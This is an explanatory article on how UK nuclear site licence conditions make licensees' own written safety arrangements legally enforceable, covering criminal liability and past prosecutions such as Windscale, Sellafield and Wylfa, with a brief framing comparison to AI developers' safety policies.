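# How nuclear licensees' own safety arrangements are enforced in UK law, and what this means for AI developers' safety policies

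## Nuclear site licences and the arrangements licensees write

In Great Britain a company may build or run a nuclear reactor on land only if it holds a nuclear site licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants these licences and normally attaches the same 36 conditions to each. Some conditions are plain rules about things such as fences and warning notices, but more of them require the licensee (the company that holds the licence) to write its own safety arrangements and carry them out. Breaching a licence condition is a crime, so a company can be prosecuted over arrangements it wrote itself.

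### ONR and the site licence

Parliament created ONR through the Energy Act 2013, and it became a statutory public corporation on 1 April 2014, according to *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026) from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The first licensing statute dates from 1959, and ONR's predecessors acted as the licensing authority from 1960 (ONR, *Licensing nuclear installations*, 2021). The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate did this work in the early decades. Before ONR existed in its present form, the licence conditions came from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general regulator of workplace safety. *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions*, a short note from the HSE years, describes a standard set of conditions, most of which require the licensee to devise and implement its own arrangements, an approach ONR inherited.

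ONR also regulates security at civil nuclear sites and enforces ordinary health and safety law at licensed sites. A company can break security law or health and safety law without breaching any licence condition.

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires a licence for reactors, unless they form part of a means of transport. It also requires one for plants that make nuclear fuel, enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and for stores that hold radioactive matter in bulk. Fusion plants do not need a licence. The map in ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) shows about three dozen varied sites, including Sellafield, EDF Energy's power stations, the Devonport naval dockyard, the weapons site at Aldermaston and a GE Healthcare site at Amersham.

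Only a body corporate can hold a licence, which in practice means a registered company, a statutory corporation or a body with a Royal Charter. If another company owns the applicant, ONR requires the applicant to show that it will be the "controlling mind" on the site, with independent authority there, even if the parent has a say over money and strategy. The licence names one body and one defined site, so one identifiable organisation is answerable at any time for what happens there. The licence has no expiry date and can last from construction to the end of clean-up, but the holder cannot transfer it, so a new operator has to get a new one.

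### What the 36 conditions cover

A safety case is the licensee's written demonstration that a plant or activity meets the relevant standards and legal requirements and that its risks are as low as is reasonably practicable. Much of the licensee's other paperwork depends on it. Licence condition (LC) 23 requires the safety case to identify the limits within which the plant is safe, and these limits become "operating rules". LC 24 requires the licensee to turn them into written operating instructions for its staff. For example, if a safety case depends on a tank staying below a certain temperature, that limit is an operating rule, and the step at which an operator reads the gauge belongs in an operating instruction.

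The grouping below is informal, but the condition numbers are official. The last column shows which conditions contain the words "make and implement adequate arrangements".

| Subject | Conditions | With the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, the site and its paperwork | LC 1 interpretation; LC 2 site boundary; LC 3 property transactions; LC 6 documents and records; LC 8 warning notices; LC 9 instructions to people on site; LC 16 site plans | 2, 3, 6 |
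| Nuclear matter, radiation and waste | LC 4 nuclear matter on site; LC 5 consignment of nuclear matter; LC 18 radiological protection; LC 32 accumulation of waste; LC 33 disposal of waste; LC 34 leaks and escapes | 18, 32 |
| People and organisation | LC 10 training; LC 12 suitably qualified and experienced persons; LC 13 nuclear safety committee; LC 17 management systems; LC 36 organisational capability | 10, 12, 36 |
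| Safety cases | LC 14 safety documentation; LC 15 periodic review | 14, 15 |
| Building, changing and dismantling plant | LC 19 construction; LC 20 design changes during construction; LC 21 commissioning; LC 22 modifications and experiments; LC 35 decommissioning | 19, 21, 22, 35 |
| Running plant | LC 23 operating rules; LC 24 operating instructions; LC 25 records of how the plant has run; LC 26 supervision by qualified people; LC 27 safety mechanisms | 24 |
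| Maintenance and shutdown | LC 28 examination, maintenance and testing; LC 29 tests that ONR specifies; LC 30 periodic shutdown; LC 31 shutdown on ONR's direction | 28 |
| Incidents and emergencies | LC 7 incidents; LC 11 emergency arrangements | 7, 11 |

That makes 18 of the 36 conditions. The wording comes from ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), still the edition on ONR's *Latest publications* page. (The count is 17 for AWE, which runs the weapons sites, because its licences carry an alternative LC 3 that simply forbids it to part with land without consent.) Three more conditions come very close to the formula. LC 4 allows the licensee to bring nuclear matter onto the site, or store it there, only in accordance with adequate arrangements that the licensee has made. LC 20 restricts design changes during construction in much the same way, and LC 17 requires adequate "quality management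 arrangements". On a generous count that includes them, 21 of the 36 work this way.

The remaining 15 consist of LC 1, which holds the definitions, and 14 conditions that mostly impose duties directly or give ONR powers. Some are quite prescriptive. LC 13 requires the nuclear safety committee to have at least seven members, with at least five at every meeting, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operation. It also gives the licensee 14 days to send ONR a full record of each meeting. LC 27 forbids the licensee to operate a plant unless suitable safety mechanisms are connected and in good working order, and the licensee cannot relax this requirement in its own documents.

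In the formula, "make" requires the licensee to have arrangements, and "implement" requires it to run the site as they describe. "Adequate" allows someone other than the licensee to judge whether the arrangements are good enough, so a company cannot satisfy a condition by writing weak arrangements and following them.

Under LC 1, an "arrangement" in the conditions means a written document, unless the context requires otherwise. An experienced crew's sound habits are therefore not arrangements until someone writes them down. LC 6 requires the licensee to make adequate records to demonstrate that it has complied. The licensee must also keep the documents that the conditions require for 30 years, unless ONR approves another period. An inspector checking compliance should therefore be able to compare the company's written arrangements with its records of what it did.

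### Training as an example

LC 10 requires the licensee to make and implement adequate arrangements for suitable training for everyone on site who has responsibility for operations that may affect safety. Its two other paragraphs cover ONR's power to approve parts of the arrangements. The condition doesn't specify what to teach, for how long, or how to test it.

The licensee's answer to that one sentence runs to many documents. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero describes the paperwork of the three companies that hold licences for Britain's current and planned power reactors as a hierarchy, with policies at the top, then organisational information, then processes and procedures, and working-level documents at the bottom. It also describes in some detail how EDF Energy Nuclear Generation, which runs the operating stations, handles training. (The report is the government's account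 of itself to other countries under a treaty, so it is better evidence of what the arrangements contain than of how faithfully people follow them.)

The top-level document is a training policy or something equivalent. *Licence Condition 10*, ONR's guide to this condition, tells inspectors to look for a document that commits the licensee to keeping its staff competent and paying for a training function. Such a policy is general enough that it would read much the same at any company.

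The next level down is the process, and at EDF training and qualification is one of the top-tier processes in the company's management system. Staff analyse jobs and tasks, design and deliver courses, provide refresher training, and assess each trainee against the course's intended results. Committees at three levels of the company review the programmes and keep them up to date.

For operations and maintenance staff, the process produces what EDF calls a task-to-training matrix. Experienced reviewers rate each task for difficulty, importance and frequency, and the ratings determine how much refresher training the task needs. The matrix also sets how often operators train on the simulator, a computer model of their own reactor on which they can rehearse accidents. The process also produces a "post and training profile" for each employee, which lists the experience, qualifications and training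 required for the post.

The documents at the bottom are the ones people use as they work. For training, these are lesson plans, course notes and assessments. On the plant, they are the work instructions that trainees have to learn to follow, including the operating instructions LC 24 requires. EDF's arrangements for plant modifications under LC 22 link the two by requiring each proposal to identify which instructions will change and who will need training as a result.

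Detailed, lower-level documents are much easier to check compliance against than a broad policy. Suppose a maintenance technician's profile calls for a refresher course every two years (an interval invented for illustration), and the technician last attended one three years ago. Anyone comparing the profile with the attendance register can see within a minute that the training is overdue. It is harder to tell whether the company has broken the policy's general commitment to competent staff. ONR's guide suggests that inspectors look for this sort of detail, for example by checking that supervisors can quickly confirm that a given person is competent and "in-date" for a given job. It also suggests sitting in on a class, or walking round the plant with an operator to see whether the training worked.

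Licensees can work from ONR's guide, which treats one method, the Systematic Approach to Training, as good practice and explains its steps, from identifying the roles that affect safety to reviewing whether the courses work. The guide is not mandatory, and a licensee may use another method. But ONR's *Technical inspection guides* page says the guides also inform licensees of what ONR expects their arrangements to contain. In practice, a licensee probably has less freedom than the wording of LC 10 suggests, because if it departs from the guide, it has to defend the alternative.

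A licensee's documents are organised around how the company works and rarely match the licence conditions one for one, so licensees usually give ONR a compliance matrix or "route map" showing where the management system deals with each condition. ONR expects an applicant to have fully developed arrangements for eight "building block" conditions, including LC 10, before it is licensed. It may also ask for a period of "shadow working", in which the applicant follows its own arrangements as if the licence were already in force. ONR's earlier guide gave six to nine months as the ideal length for this period.

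### Why the method is left to the licensee

ONR describes most of its conditions as goal-setting, meaning that the condition specifies the result and the licensee chooses the means and answers for them. Britain could instead have written the training programme into law, with a regulator that fixed the syllabus, the simulator hours and the pass mark and inspected every site against them. The strongest reason for setting goals is the variety of the sites. LC 10, the training condition, has to work at a running power station, at a submarine dockyard and at a station halfway through demolition. A detailed rule that suited one of them would be useless or harmful at another, and ONR would have to rewrite it each time a site moved from construction to operation and then to dismantling. With goals, the wording of the conditions can stay nearly identical everywhere while the arrangements change. The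 Department for Energy Security and Net Zero makes roughly this argument when it credits the system with securing high standards across very different facilities without detailed rule-making by the regulator. Goal-setting also keeps responsibility with the licensee, because if the regulator wrote the rules in full, a company whose plant obeyed them all and still went wrong would have a ready excuse.

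The drawback is that somebody has to judge whether each company's text is adequate, which can't be measured. ONR tries to keep those judgements consistent by using published guidance, above all its Safety Assessment Principles, the criteria its inspectors use to assess safety cases. ONR consulted on a revision of this guidance in the summer of 2026 and expected to publish the final version in December, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. ONR also thinks the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's November 2025 report could lead to significant changes in how Britain regulates new nuclear projects.

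The law requires a nuclear licensee to keep on file extensive, often detailed documents about its own conduct. Staff in most organisations sometimes skip written procedures, and this usually concerns nobody outside the organisation. But a licence condition backs a nuclear licensee's procedures, which raises the question of what follows in law when the licensee does not do what it wrote. Developers of the most capable AI models also write documents on how they will assess and limit severe risks, and the same question arises where a law binds them to those documents.

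## How failing to follow a company's own procedure becomes an offence

Contravening a condition of a nuclear site licence is an offence, and a licensee can comply with many of the conditions only by doing what its own documents require. Breaking a company procedure can therefore be an offence, although it is not one in itself. How directly a breach of procedure leads to an offence depends on the wording of the condition.

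In an invented example, a licensee keeps radioactive material in a store with a radiation alarm. Under its written procedure, a supervisor tests the alarm every month and signs a form, and then an engineer who took no part in the test checks the results and signs as well. In March the engineer was busy elsewhere and never checked the results, so the engineer's signature is missing from the form. The test took place on time, the supervisor was qualified and the alarm worked.

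### From the Act to the missing signature

Section 4 of the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* requires the licensing authority, which in Great Britain is ONR, to attach to every licence the conditions it "considers necessary or desirable in the interests of safety", including safety in accidents as well as normal operation. ONR can add, vary or revoke these conditions at any time in writing. It may also attach any conditions it considers appropriate on the handling, treatment and disposal of nuclear matter.

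ONR doesn't need Parliament's agreement to any of this. It must consult the environmental regulator if a condition affects radioactive waste, and consider the views of organisations, such as trade unions, that represent people with duties on the site. Section 4 doesn't use the word "arrangements", so the duty to write and follow them comes from ONR's conditions.

One of those conditions, LC 28(1), requires adequate arrangements for the regular and systematic testing of all plant that may affect safety. This covers the alarm, so the company writes a test procedure that includes the sentence about the engineer's signature. Under section 4(10), if a condition is contravened, the licensee is guilty of an offence, and so is "any person having duties upon the site in question who committed the contravention".

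Parliament wrote the offence, ONR wrote the licence condition, and the company wrote the instruction that nobody followed in March. The company can normally change that instruction whenever it likes, except where ONR has approved the text. Changing it also changes what the criminal law requires of the company.

### What the prosecution has to prove

The quotations in this table come from ONR's handbook of the conditions. The last column applies each kind of wording to the March test.

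| Wording | Where it appears | What the prosecution has to prove | The missing signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "make and implement adequate arrangements" | 18 conditions, including LC 10 and LC 28(1) | The licensee had no adequate arrangements, or had them and did not implement them | Arguable |
| "except in accordance with adequate arrangements" | LC 4 and LC 20 | Something happened outside adequate arrangements | No offence, unless the arrangements for storing material depend on the test |
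| A direct duty to work to a written document | LC 23(3), LC 24(1) and LC 28(6) | The document applied, and the work departed from it | Probably an offence under LC 24(1) and LC 28(6) |
| A direct duty that mentions no company document | LC 26 and LC 27, for example | The licensee did not do what the condition itself requires | No offence, because a qualified supervisor ran the test and the alarm worked |

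LC 4 requires each arrival of nuclear matter on the site, and the storage of each item there, to follow adequate arrangements made by the company. Suppose those arrangements forbid staff to put a new drum in the store until that month's alarm form has both signatures. If someone puts a drum there in March before the March form has both, that single drum is a contravention, and the prosecution doesn't have to prove how the company usually behaves. If the arrangements were inadequate from the start, a drum that arrived exactly as they prescribed would also be a contravention. According to *LC 4* (2023), ONR's guide to the condition for its inspectors, adequate arrangements include a safety case for moving the material, suitable storage, records of what is where, and enough trained staff.

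The word "except" may also help the prosecution. In England and Wales, section 101 of the Magistrates' Courts Act 1980 requires a defendant who relies on an exception to prove that it applies. A prosecutor could argue that the licensee must therefore prove that its arrangements were adequate and that the drum arrived in accordance with them. The licensee would reply that acting outside the arrangements is the offence itself, so the prosecution must prove it. The wording of the condition doesn't settle which argument is right.

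The direct duties bind a company most tightly to its own documents. LC 23(3) requires the licensee to keep operations "at all times controlled and carried out in compliance with such operating rules". LC 24(1) requires it to have "all operations which may affect safety" done "in accordance with written instructions". Under LC 28(6), qualified people working under a qualified supervisor must do every examination, inspection, maintenance job and test "in accordance with schemes laid down in writing" and "within the intervals specified in the plant maintenance schedule". None of these paragraphs contains the word "adequate", so the prosecution can prove a breach without any argument about the document's quality.

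LC 1 defines "operations" to include testing. Testing the alarm is surely an operation that may affect safety, so the written test procedure is an operating instruction under LC 24 as well as a scheme under LC 28. The prosecution would need to prove that the procedure required the engineer's check and that the check did not happen.

The company's best argument depends on how it drafted the procedure. If the engineer's check is a numbered step in the test, the company did not carry out the test as written. If the engineer only signs the paperwork afterwards, the company can argue that it carried out the test exactly as the scheme required and that only the record was incomplete. LC 28(9), which covers the record, requires the test report to be signed only by the person the licensee appointed to control and supervise the test, so the engineer's signature is the company's own additional requirement.

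The same facts aren't a breach of LC 23, because a typical operating rule for the store would require the alarm to be available whenever there is material inside, and in March it was. ONR's *LC 23* (2024) tells inspectors that each operating rule should make absolutely clear whether a breach has occurred, and that licensees should define the rules in terms of things operators can measure or observe. Such a rule is easier for operators to follow and for a prosecutor to use.

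### Writing inadequate arrangements, and not carrying out adequate ones

A licensee can commit an offence by writing inadequate arrangements, even if its staff follow them exactly. If the company's arrangements had required an alarm test only once every ten years, and staff had carried out each test on time, the company would still have been guilty of failing to make adequate arrangements. A similar rule applies to the direct duties. A worker who follows a dangerous instruction satisfies LC 24(1), but the licensee breaches LC 24(2) if the instructions leave out anything necessary in the interests of safety.

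ONR inspects a licensee's arrangements and its compliance with them separately, and its guide to LC 4 has a list of checks for each. *LC 26* (2025), ONR's guide to the condition on control and supervision, calls implementation the greater test, since a licensee may have a comprehensive set of documents and still supervise badly.

To prove that arrangements were inadequate, a prosecutor has to persuade magistrates or a jury, beyond reasonable doubt, that the documents fell below a standard that the conditions don't define. That probably means expert witnesses on both sides and a long argument about ONR's guidance, which is not mandatory. If the charge is that the company didn't carry out its arrangements, the prosecutor can compare the procedure with the form and show where they differ.

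Schedule 10 to the *Energy Act 2013* applies to licence offences. Where the legislation requires someone to record that they have complied with it, a missing entry is admissible as evidence that they did not comply, and in Scotland it is sufficient evidence. This rule applies more clearly to a missing test report than to the engineer's missing signature, because only the company's procedure required the signature, though the company would still find the half-signed form hard to explain.

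Under the "make and implement" conditions, arguing that a procedure was poor is a bad defence to an accusation of not following it, because this amounts to admitting that the company's arrangements were inadequate. The company is much safer arguing that its procedure was better than it had to be.

### Whether the company has to be at fault

Parliament left words such as "knowingly" or "recklessly" out of section 4(10), although it put a mental element into other offences in the same scheme. Part 3 of the *Energy Act 2013* makes it an offence to interfere with safety equipment "intentionally or recklessly", or to give required information that one knows to be false.

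That isn't conclusive, because English courts presume that a crime requires a guilty mind unless the statute clearly implies otherwise. In *Gammon v Attorney-General of Hong Kong* (1984), the Privy Council held that the presumption can give way where a law concerns public safety and strict liability would make people more careful. The case is a fairly close parallel, because the builders were accused of departing materially from plans that the authorities had approved. The Privy Council held that the prosecution did not have to prove they knew the departure was material.

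On that reasoning the licensee's liability looks strict, because the subject is nuclear safety, the defendant is a company that chose to enter a licensed industry, and many conditions require the licensee to "ensure" a result. Section 4(10) also supports this reading, since it makes the licensee guilty whenever there is a contravention but an individual guilty only if that person committed it. In its guide to LC 26, ONR likewise tells inspectors that the licensee is guilty even if a tenant or contractor committed the contravention.

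In the alarm example, the company might show that it trained the engineer, sent reminders and audited the forms every quarter. Section 4 contains no defence of having taken reasonable care, so these precautions would not lead to an acquittal if the missing check was a contravention. They could well affect the sentence, or ONR's decision whether to prosecute.

Strict liability is less harsh than it sounds, though, because some of the conditions don't require perfection. Some require only "adequate" arrangements. LC 34 requires the licensee to prevent leaks of radioactive material only "so far as is reasonably practicable", so a leak that no reasonable precaution would have stopped is not a contravention. The prosecution also seems to bear the burden of proof on that point. Schedule 10 allows the burden to be reversed, so that the defendant has to prove it could not reasonably have done more,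 but only where regulations create the offence and provide for the reversal. The offence of contravening a licence condition is instead created by section 4(10), which is in an Act.

In its guide to LC 23, ONR reads reasonable practicability into a condition that doesn't mention it. It tells inspectors that "at all times" may in some cases mean a check once per shift. This is a sensible way to run inspections, since nobody can watch every gauge continuously, but it is weaker as an interpretation of the law. The guide doesn't bind a court, and a prosecutor could point out that LC 34 is qualified by reasonable practicability while LC 23(3) is not.

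### Whether one lapse is enough

Under the direct duties, a single lapse is a contravention. LC 24(1) applies to "all operations" and LC 28(6) to "every" test, so a company that carried out 119 alarm tests correctly and one incorrectly has contravened each condition once. LC 4 works the same way because it covers each delivery and each drum.

It is harder to decide whether a company has failed to "implement" its arrangements. Suppose the 120 tests cover ten years, and the engineer's signature is missing only from the form for March. Most people would say that the company had implemented its procedure and that somebody had made one mistake. If the signature were missing from 40 forms, most people would say that the company had not implemented it. Even in the first case, the prosecution could argue that LC 28(1) has no word like "substantially" or "generally" in it, that the arrangements required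 two signatures on every form, and that the company did not implement them in March.

The more tolerant reading seems better, for two reasons. First, the conditions use words such as "every", "all" and "at all times" where they are meant to cover each occasion, but "make and implement" has no such qualifier. Second, good arrangements allow for mistakes. ONR's guide to LC 26 suggests that a licensee should have checks and balances for reporting and dealing with non-compliances, which would make little sense if an adequately run site never had any. If the company's quarterly audit had found the blank space in April and a manager had sent the engineer back to check the results, the arrangements would seem to have been working.

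This hardly matters for the alarm test, because a prosecutor can rely on LC 24 or LC 28(6) instead. It matters more for subjects such as training, where LC 10 has only the formula. One technician whose refresher course is overdue is weak evidence that the company has not implemented its training arrangements. Thirty such technicians, or one whose manager had ignored three reminders, would be much stronger evidence.

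### Rules stricter than safety requires

The company might be able to show that one signature was enough, because the alarm is simple, its supervisors are experienced, and similar sites manage without a second check. LC 28(9) requires only one signature. Can it be an offence for the company to break a rule that it did not have to write?

The answer again depends on the condition. Under "make and implement adequate arrangements", the company can argue that the law requires only adequate arrangements. On that argument, a site that tests its alarm monthly under a qualified supervisor has implemented adequate arrangements, even if its written procedures require more. ONR's guide to LC 23 gives this some support. It describes "good practice" as adequate for compliance with the licence, and "best practice" as more than adequate, something for licensees and ONR to aspire to. By those definitions,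 a company that writes best practice into its procedures but achieves only good practice is still doing enough to comply.

The prosecution would answer that the condition requires the licensee to implement the arrangements it made, and those arrangements required two signatures. It might add that a rule which looks like an extra is often necessary. Perhaps the company tests the alarm monthly instead of weekly because two people look at each result, or perhaps its safety case assumes a low rate of human error that only a second check can achieve. In either case, the arrangements would not be adequate without the engineer. A fair way to decide would be to ask whether the arrangements would still be adequate without the rule. If they would, the company has a respectable defence under LC 28(1).

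That defence is much weaker under LC 24. LC 24(2) requires operating instructions to "include" any instructions necessary in the interests of safety, so they may also contain unnecessary ones. LC 24(1) requires the licensee to follow the instructions without distinguishing between the two. As written, it makes departing from an unnecessary instruction a contravention if the operation may affect safety. LC 28(6) is similar, but its opening words include "in the interests of safety". The licensee could argue that this phrase limits the duty to the parts of a scheme that matter for safety, but it reads more naturally as an explanation of why the duty exists.

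LC 23, by contrast, defines operating rules as the conditions and limits "necessary in the interests of safety", so a stricter limit that the company adopts out of caution is not an operating rule. ONR expects safety cases to distinguish the two, and its guide criticises licensees whose low-hazard rules look just like the rules that control major hazards.

For example, the safety case might require the alarm to sound at a radiation level of 10 units, while the company prefers to set it at 7. If the setting drifts up to 8, the company has not broken an operating rule. But if its operating instructions tell staff to reset any alarm they find above 7, and they find this one at 8 and don't reset it, the company may well have broken LC 24.

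So a company that writes a stricter procedure than it needs takes on some legal risk that a company with a less strict procedure avoids. It could remove most of that risk by deleting the requirement for an engineer's signature, even though this second check probably does some good.

### When individuals are liable

The supervisor and the engineer in the alarm example both have duties on the site, so section 4(10) can apply to either if that person "committed the contravention". The phrase is slightly awkward because the conditions place most of their duties on the licensee. LC 28(8) requires the person supervising a test to tell the licensee at once about any sign of a safety problem, but nothing in LC 28 requires an engineer to make a second check. The phrase presumably also covers a person whose act or omission put the licensee in breach. That would most clearly include the engineer who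 didn't do the check, and it may include the supervisor if the procedure made the supervisor responsible for completing the form before filing it. The subsection has no mental element for individuals either, but a court might be slower to read it as imposing strict liability on an employee who faces prison than on a company that faces a fine.

Under Schedule 10, someone whose act or default causes another person to commit the offence is also guilty, whether or not anyone prosecutes that other person. This could apply to a planner in an office fifty miles away who sent the engineer to another job every time a test was due.

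Employees also have their own duty under section 102 of the Energy Act to co-operate with anyone who has a legal requirement to meet, so far as is necessary for that person to meet it. Failing to do so is an offence. An engineer who refuses to do second checks has failed to co-operate, but it would be hard to say the same of one who was never told about the March test.

Covering up the lapse could be much worse than the lapse itself. If the supervisor noticed the blank space in April and forged the engineer's signature, that would be an intentional false entry in a document the licence requires the company to make. Section 105 of the Energy Act makes this a separate offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, and it would apply even though the alarm had worked all along.

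The rule for directors and managers is in paragraph 7 of Schedule 10 to the Energy Act, which section 106 brings in. The prosecution has to prove that the company committed an offence, and that an officer of the company consented to it or connived at it, or that it was attributable to the officer's neglect. Roughly, a director who tells staff to skip the second check in busy months consents, and one who knows that they skip it and chooses to ignore it connives.

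Neglect covers more cases. Suppose the operations director had learned from an internal audit in January that a third of the alarm forms lacked a second signature, and had done nothing. The missing check in March would then be fairly easy to attribute to the director's neglect. Actual knowledge may not be necessary. In *R v P* (2007), a case on similar wording in general health and safety law, the Court of Appeal treated as relevant whether the circumstances should have prompted the officer to make inquiries. A director who had no such warning, and no reason to look at alarm forms, is not guilty merely because of their position.

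Paragraph 7 defines an officer as a "director, manager, secretary or other similar officer", or anyone who purports to act as one. In *R v Boal* (1992), a fire safety case, the Court of Appeal held that the word "manager" was meant for people with real authority over the company's policy. It quashed the convictions of a bookshop's assistant general manager, who had been running the shop while his superior was away. The person in charge of the alarm store on a night shift may therefore fall outside paragraph 7 even if their job title includes "manager", though section 4(10) could still apply to them directly.

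### Penalties and who can bring a case

Section 4(11) used to set the penalties for both England and Wales and Scotland. The *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 (Magistrates’ Court Sentencing Powers) Regulations 2023* split them, so in the version in force in May 2026 section 4(11) covers only Scotland, and the penalties for England and Wales are in section 4(10A). (As printed on the government's legislation site, section 4(10A) applies to an offence "under subsection (7)", which in section 4 is just a definition of radioactive waste. It is presumably a slip for subsection (10).)

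The Crown Court in England and Wales can impose up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both for this offence. Magistrates can also impose an unlimited fine, and they can imprison an individual for up to the general limit on their powers, which was 12 months in spring 2026, according to the Magistrates' Association's *Speaking up for members May 2026*. The *Courts and Tribunals Bill*, then before Parliament, would allow ministers to raise that limit to 18 or 24 months. It would also remove a defendant's right to choose a Crown Court trial for offences that either court can hear, including this one.

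The maximum in Scotland is also two years in prison and an unlimited fine after trial on indictment. In summary proceedings, it is 12 months and £20,000. The Act sets a maximum of five years on indictment for Northern Ireland, where ONR does not license sites. A company can't go to prison, so the licensee is normally fined.

A court can also order a convicted defendant to put right whatever is within its power, either as well as punishing it or instead. In the alarm case, it might order the company to introduce a system that rejects any form without both signatures. Ignoring such an order is a further offence, again with a maximum of two years in prison.

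If the company had missed the March test altogether, the offence might also have continued until the test was done. Under Schedule 10, an offence of failing to do something by a time fixed "by or under" the legislation continues until someone does it. The company set the test date in its own maintenance schedule, but LC 28(6) makes that schedule binding, so a prosecutor could argue that the date is fixed under the Act.

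In England and Wales, only ONR, one of its inspectors or the Director of Public Prosecutions can start a prosecution without the Director's consent. A neighbour or campaign group that got hold of the March form would need that consent to prosecute the company. In practice, it is mostly up to ONR whether a missing signature leads to a prosecution.

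## Prosecutions for breaching licence conditions

Prosecutors have seldom used this offence. Press and parliamentary records contain five prosecutions for breaching licence conditions, and probably a sixth, all between 1989 and 2006. The largest fine was £500,000. Every defendant whose plea is on record pleaded guilty, so the courts have apparently never held a trial about what the conditions mean.

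### Windscale, where the regulator chose not to prosecute

In March 1979 a leak of highly radioactive liquid was discovered at Windscale, the Cumbrian site now called Sellafield. A minister gave Parliament HSE's findings the following year (Hansard, 1980). The liquid came from building B701, which had been unused for more than 20 years, since before the site's operator, British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL), existed. When a valve in the reprocessing plant was in a certain position, liquid splashed into an old pipe that led to the building. It slowly filled a disused tank there and overflowed into a sump, a pit for catching spills. Staff did not empty the sump as their instructions required, so it overflowed too, and the liquid seeped through the steel cladding of the walls into the ground.

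HSE considered charging BNFL with failing to provide a safe system of work under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. It rejected this charge because BNFL's routine monitoring of its people, their clothing and the areas they worked in would have prevented any significant hazard, even if the leak had been above ground. HSE also considered a charge of breaching the site licence, and found that BNFL had failed to comply with the licence conditions in a number of respects. It still decided not to prosecute because of the plant's history, the nature of the contravention, BNFL's prompt action once it knew of the leak, and the effectiveness of BNFL's general protection against radiation.

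HSE instead published the details and required BNFL to install safety mechanisms in B701 and test them regularly, cut the building off from every source of radioactive liquid, decontaminate it, and monitor the soil for movement. BNFL also had to train senior staff at Windscale so that they would not breach the licence in this way again.

The plant's history is the strongest of the four reasons, because BNFL had inherited a forgotten building that nobody seems to have decommissioned. The company's prompt repairs are a weaker reason. They would normally justify a smaller fine, and if they were enough to prevent a prosecution, almost any licensee that cleaned up properly could avoid one.

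### The first prosecutions

A spokesman for the inspectorate said it had used prosecution "as a means of administering control to the industry" only since 1989 (Wilkie, 1993, *BNFL fined over safety breach at Sellafield*).

The earliest case on record concerned Hunterston A, a power station run by the South of Scotland Electricity Board. In August 1988 the Board reported that the fuel supply valves in the station's diesel generator system had been closed. One of the station's key operating rules required enough diesel plant to be ready in an emergency. No radioactivity had escaped, and ministers saw no immediate danger to anyone, but Kilmarnock Sheriff Court fined the Board £1,500 on 6 February 1989, a Scottish Office minister told the Commons (Hansard, 1989). The minister praised the Board for reporting the matter so openly, but it was still prosecuted, whereas good behaviour after the event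 had helped to prevent a prosecution at Windscale.

Later that year the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state body that ran the power stations in England and Wales, pleaded guilty to charges brought by the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate. An energy minister confirmed in Hansard (1989) that HSE had never before prosecuted the Board for breaching its licence conditions. He did not name the station or say how large the fines were.

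BNFL also paid a £1,000 fine for moving fuel around Sellafield without a working instrument package and alarm system. The government lists this fine under 1989 in a record of BNFL's fines printed in Hansard (2000). It was probably for breaching a licence condition too, because the licence governs movements of fuel within a site, but the list uses the words "site licence condition" only for two later cases.

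### An overridden interlock and a dry flask

The first of those two later cases concerned a store for vitrified waste, which is liquid waste set in glass. An interlock prevented staff from opening a heavy shielding door by mistake while a flask of waste stood behind it. In April 1992 BNFL discovered that somebody had overridden the interlock. The company caught the error before anyone received a dose of radiation. The event appears in the government's list as an "unauthorised override", which suggests that BNFL had a procedure for authorising overrides and that staff had not followed it.

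BNFL pleaded guilty to four charges of breaching the site licence. Whitehaven magistrates fined it £6,000 in total on 26 February 1993 and awarded the inspectorate £10,757 in costs, so the legal bill cost BNFL more than the punishment did. (The government's list puts the fine under 1992, the year of the incident.)

The inspectorate had investigated an earlier, similar incident at BNFL and did not prosecute. In September 1991, staff in the vitrification plant raised a container of waste while two safety doors stood open after maintenance. An interlock should have made it impossible to open both doors at once. Anyone standing nearby could have received a high dose of radiation, but an operator noticed the problem on a television monitor. Jim Furness, one of the inspectors, told Wilkie that the inspectorate had hoped BNFL would remove the weakness from its safety systems, and had explicitly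 told the company so.

The second case arose in March 1994, when BNFL moved a flask of uranium rods across the Sellafield site. The magazine holding the rods should have been full of water to prevent them from catching fire. *BNFL fined after safety breaches at Sellafield* (Wilkie, 1995) reports that a shift foreman certified that the magazine contained the correct amount of water when it was empty. When an alarm sounded, the foreman said it was false and authorised the journey. A further check showed the alarm was genuine, but another shift manager still authorised the journey.

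BNFL pleaded guilty to five breaches of safety rules and to keeping inadequate records. On 24 July 1995 the Whitehaven magistrates fined it £15,000, with £1,600 in costs. They could fine it at most £5,000 a charge, so if there were six charges, as the report implies, the fine was half the maximum. The presiding magistrate, Gillian Kerrush, spoke of "a certain amount of complacency" about the alarm, and said staff had not completed the authorisations.

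This case depends on paperwork more than the other early cases do. BNFL had a system of certificates and authorisations to stop a dry flask from leaving, but its staff followed the system only in form and let one leave. BNFL reprimanded the shift manager and five workers. It also modified the plant so that a flask without water could not leave, which meant it no longer relied on staff to follow this rule. That was sensible, given that the company had already paid £1,000 for moving fuel without a working alarm.

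### Wylfa was probably not a licence-condition case

An incident at the Wylfa power station on Anglesey led to a much larger fine in the same year. On 31 July 1993 the station's operator, Nuclear Electric, was refuelling a running reactor when a crane's metal grab fell into one of the fuel channels. The grab could have blocked the coolant gas, causing the fuel in the channel to overheat and begin to melt. Managers kept the reactor running for nine hours after they realised the grab was missing.

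At Mold Crown Court in September 1995, the prosecution blamed much of this on money, arguing that officials had been anxious to avoid penalties from the National Grid for shutting a reactor. The chief nuclear inspector, Sam Harbison, called the events potentially the most serious of his time in the post, according to The Independent's *Nuclear Electric 'put cost ahead of safety'* (1995). Nuclear Electric's barrister replied that experienced men had thought hard and reached the wrong answer, because they believed a blocked channel would have melted the metal cladding around the fuel within seconds and they saw no sign of melting.

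Mr Justice Morland fined Nuclear Electric £250,000 and ordered it to pay £138,000 in costs. The Independent's *'There was never any chance of melt-down'* reports him saying that the law imposed "absolute obligations" and that the penalties for breaching them should "at least to a degree hurt". This fine probably did not hurt the company, since the state owned it. Hansard (1995) records a minister conceding to the House of Lords that the taxpayer would in effect pay the fine.

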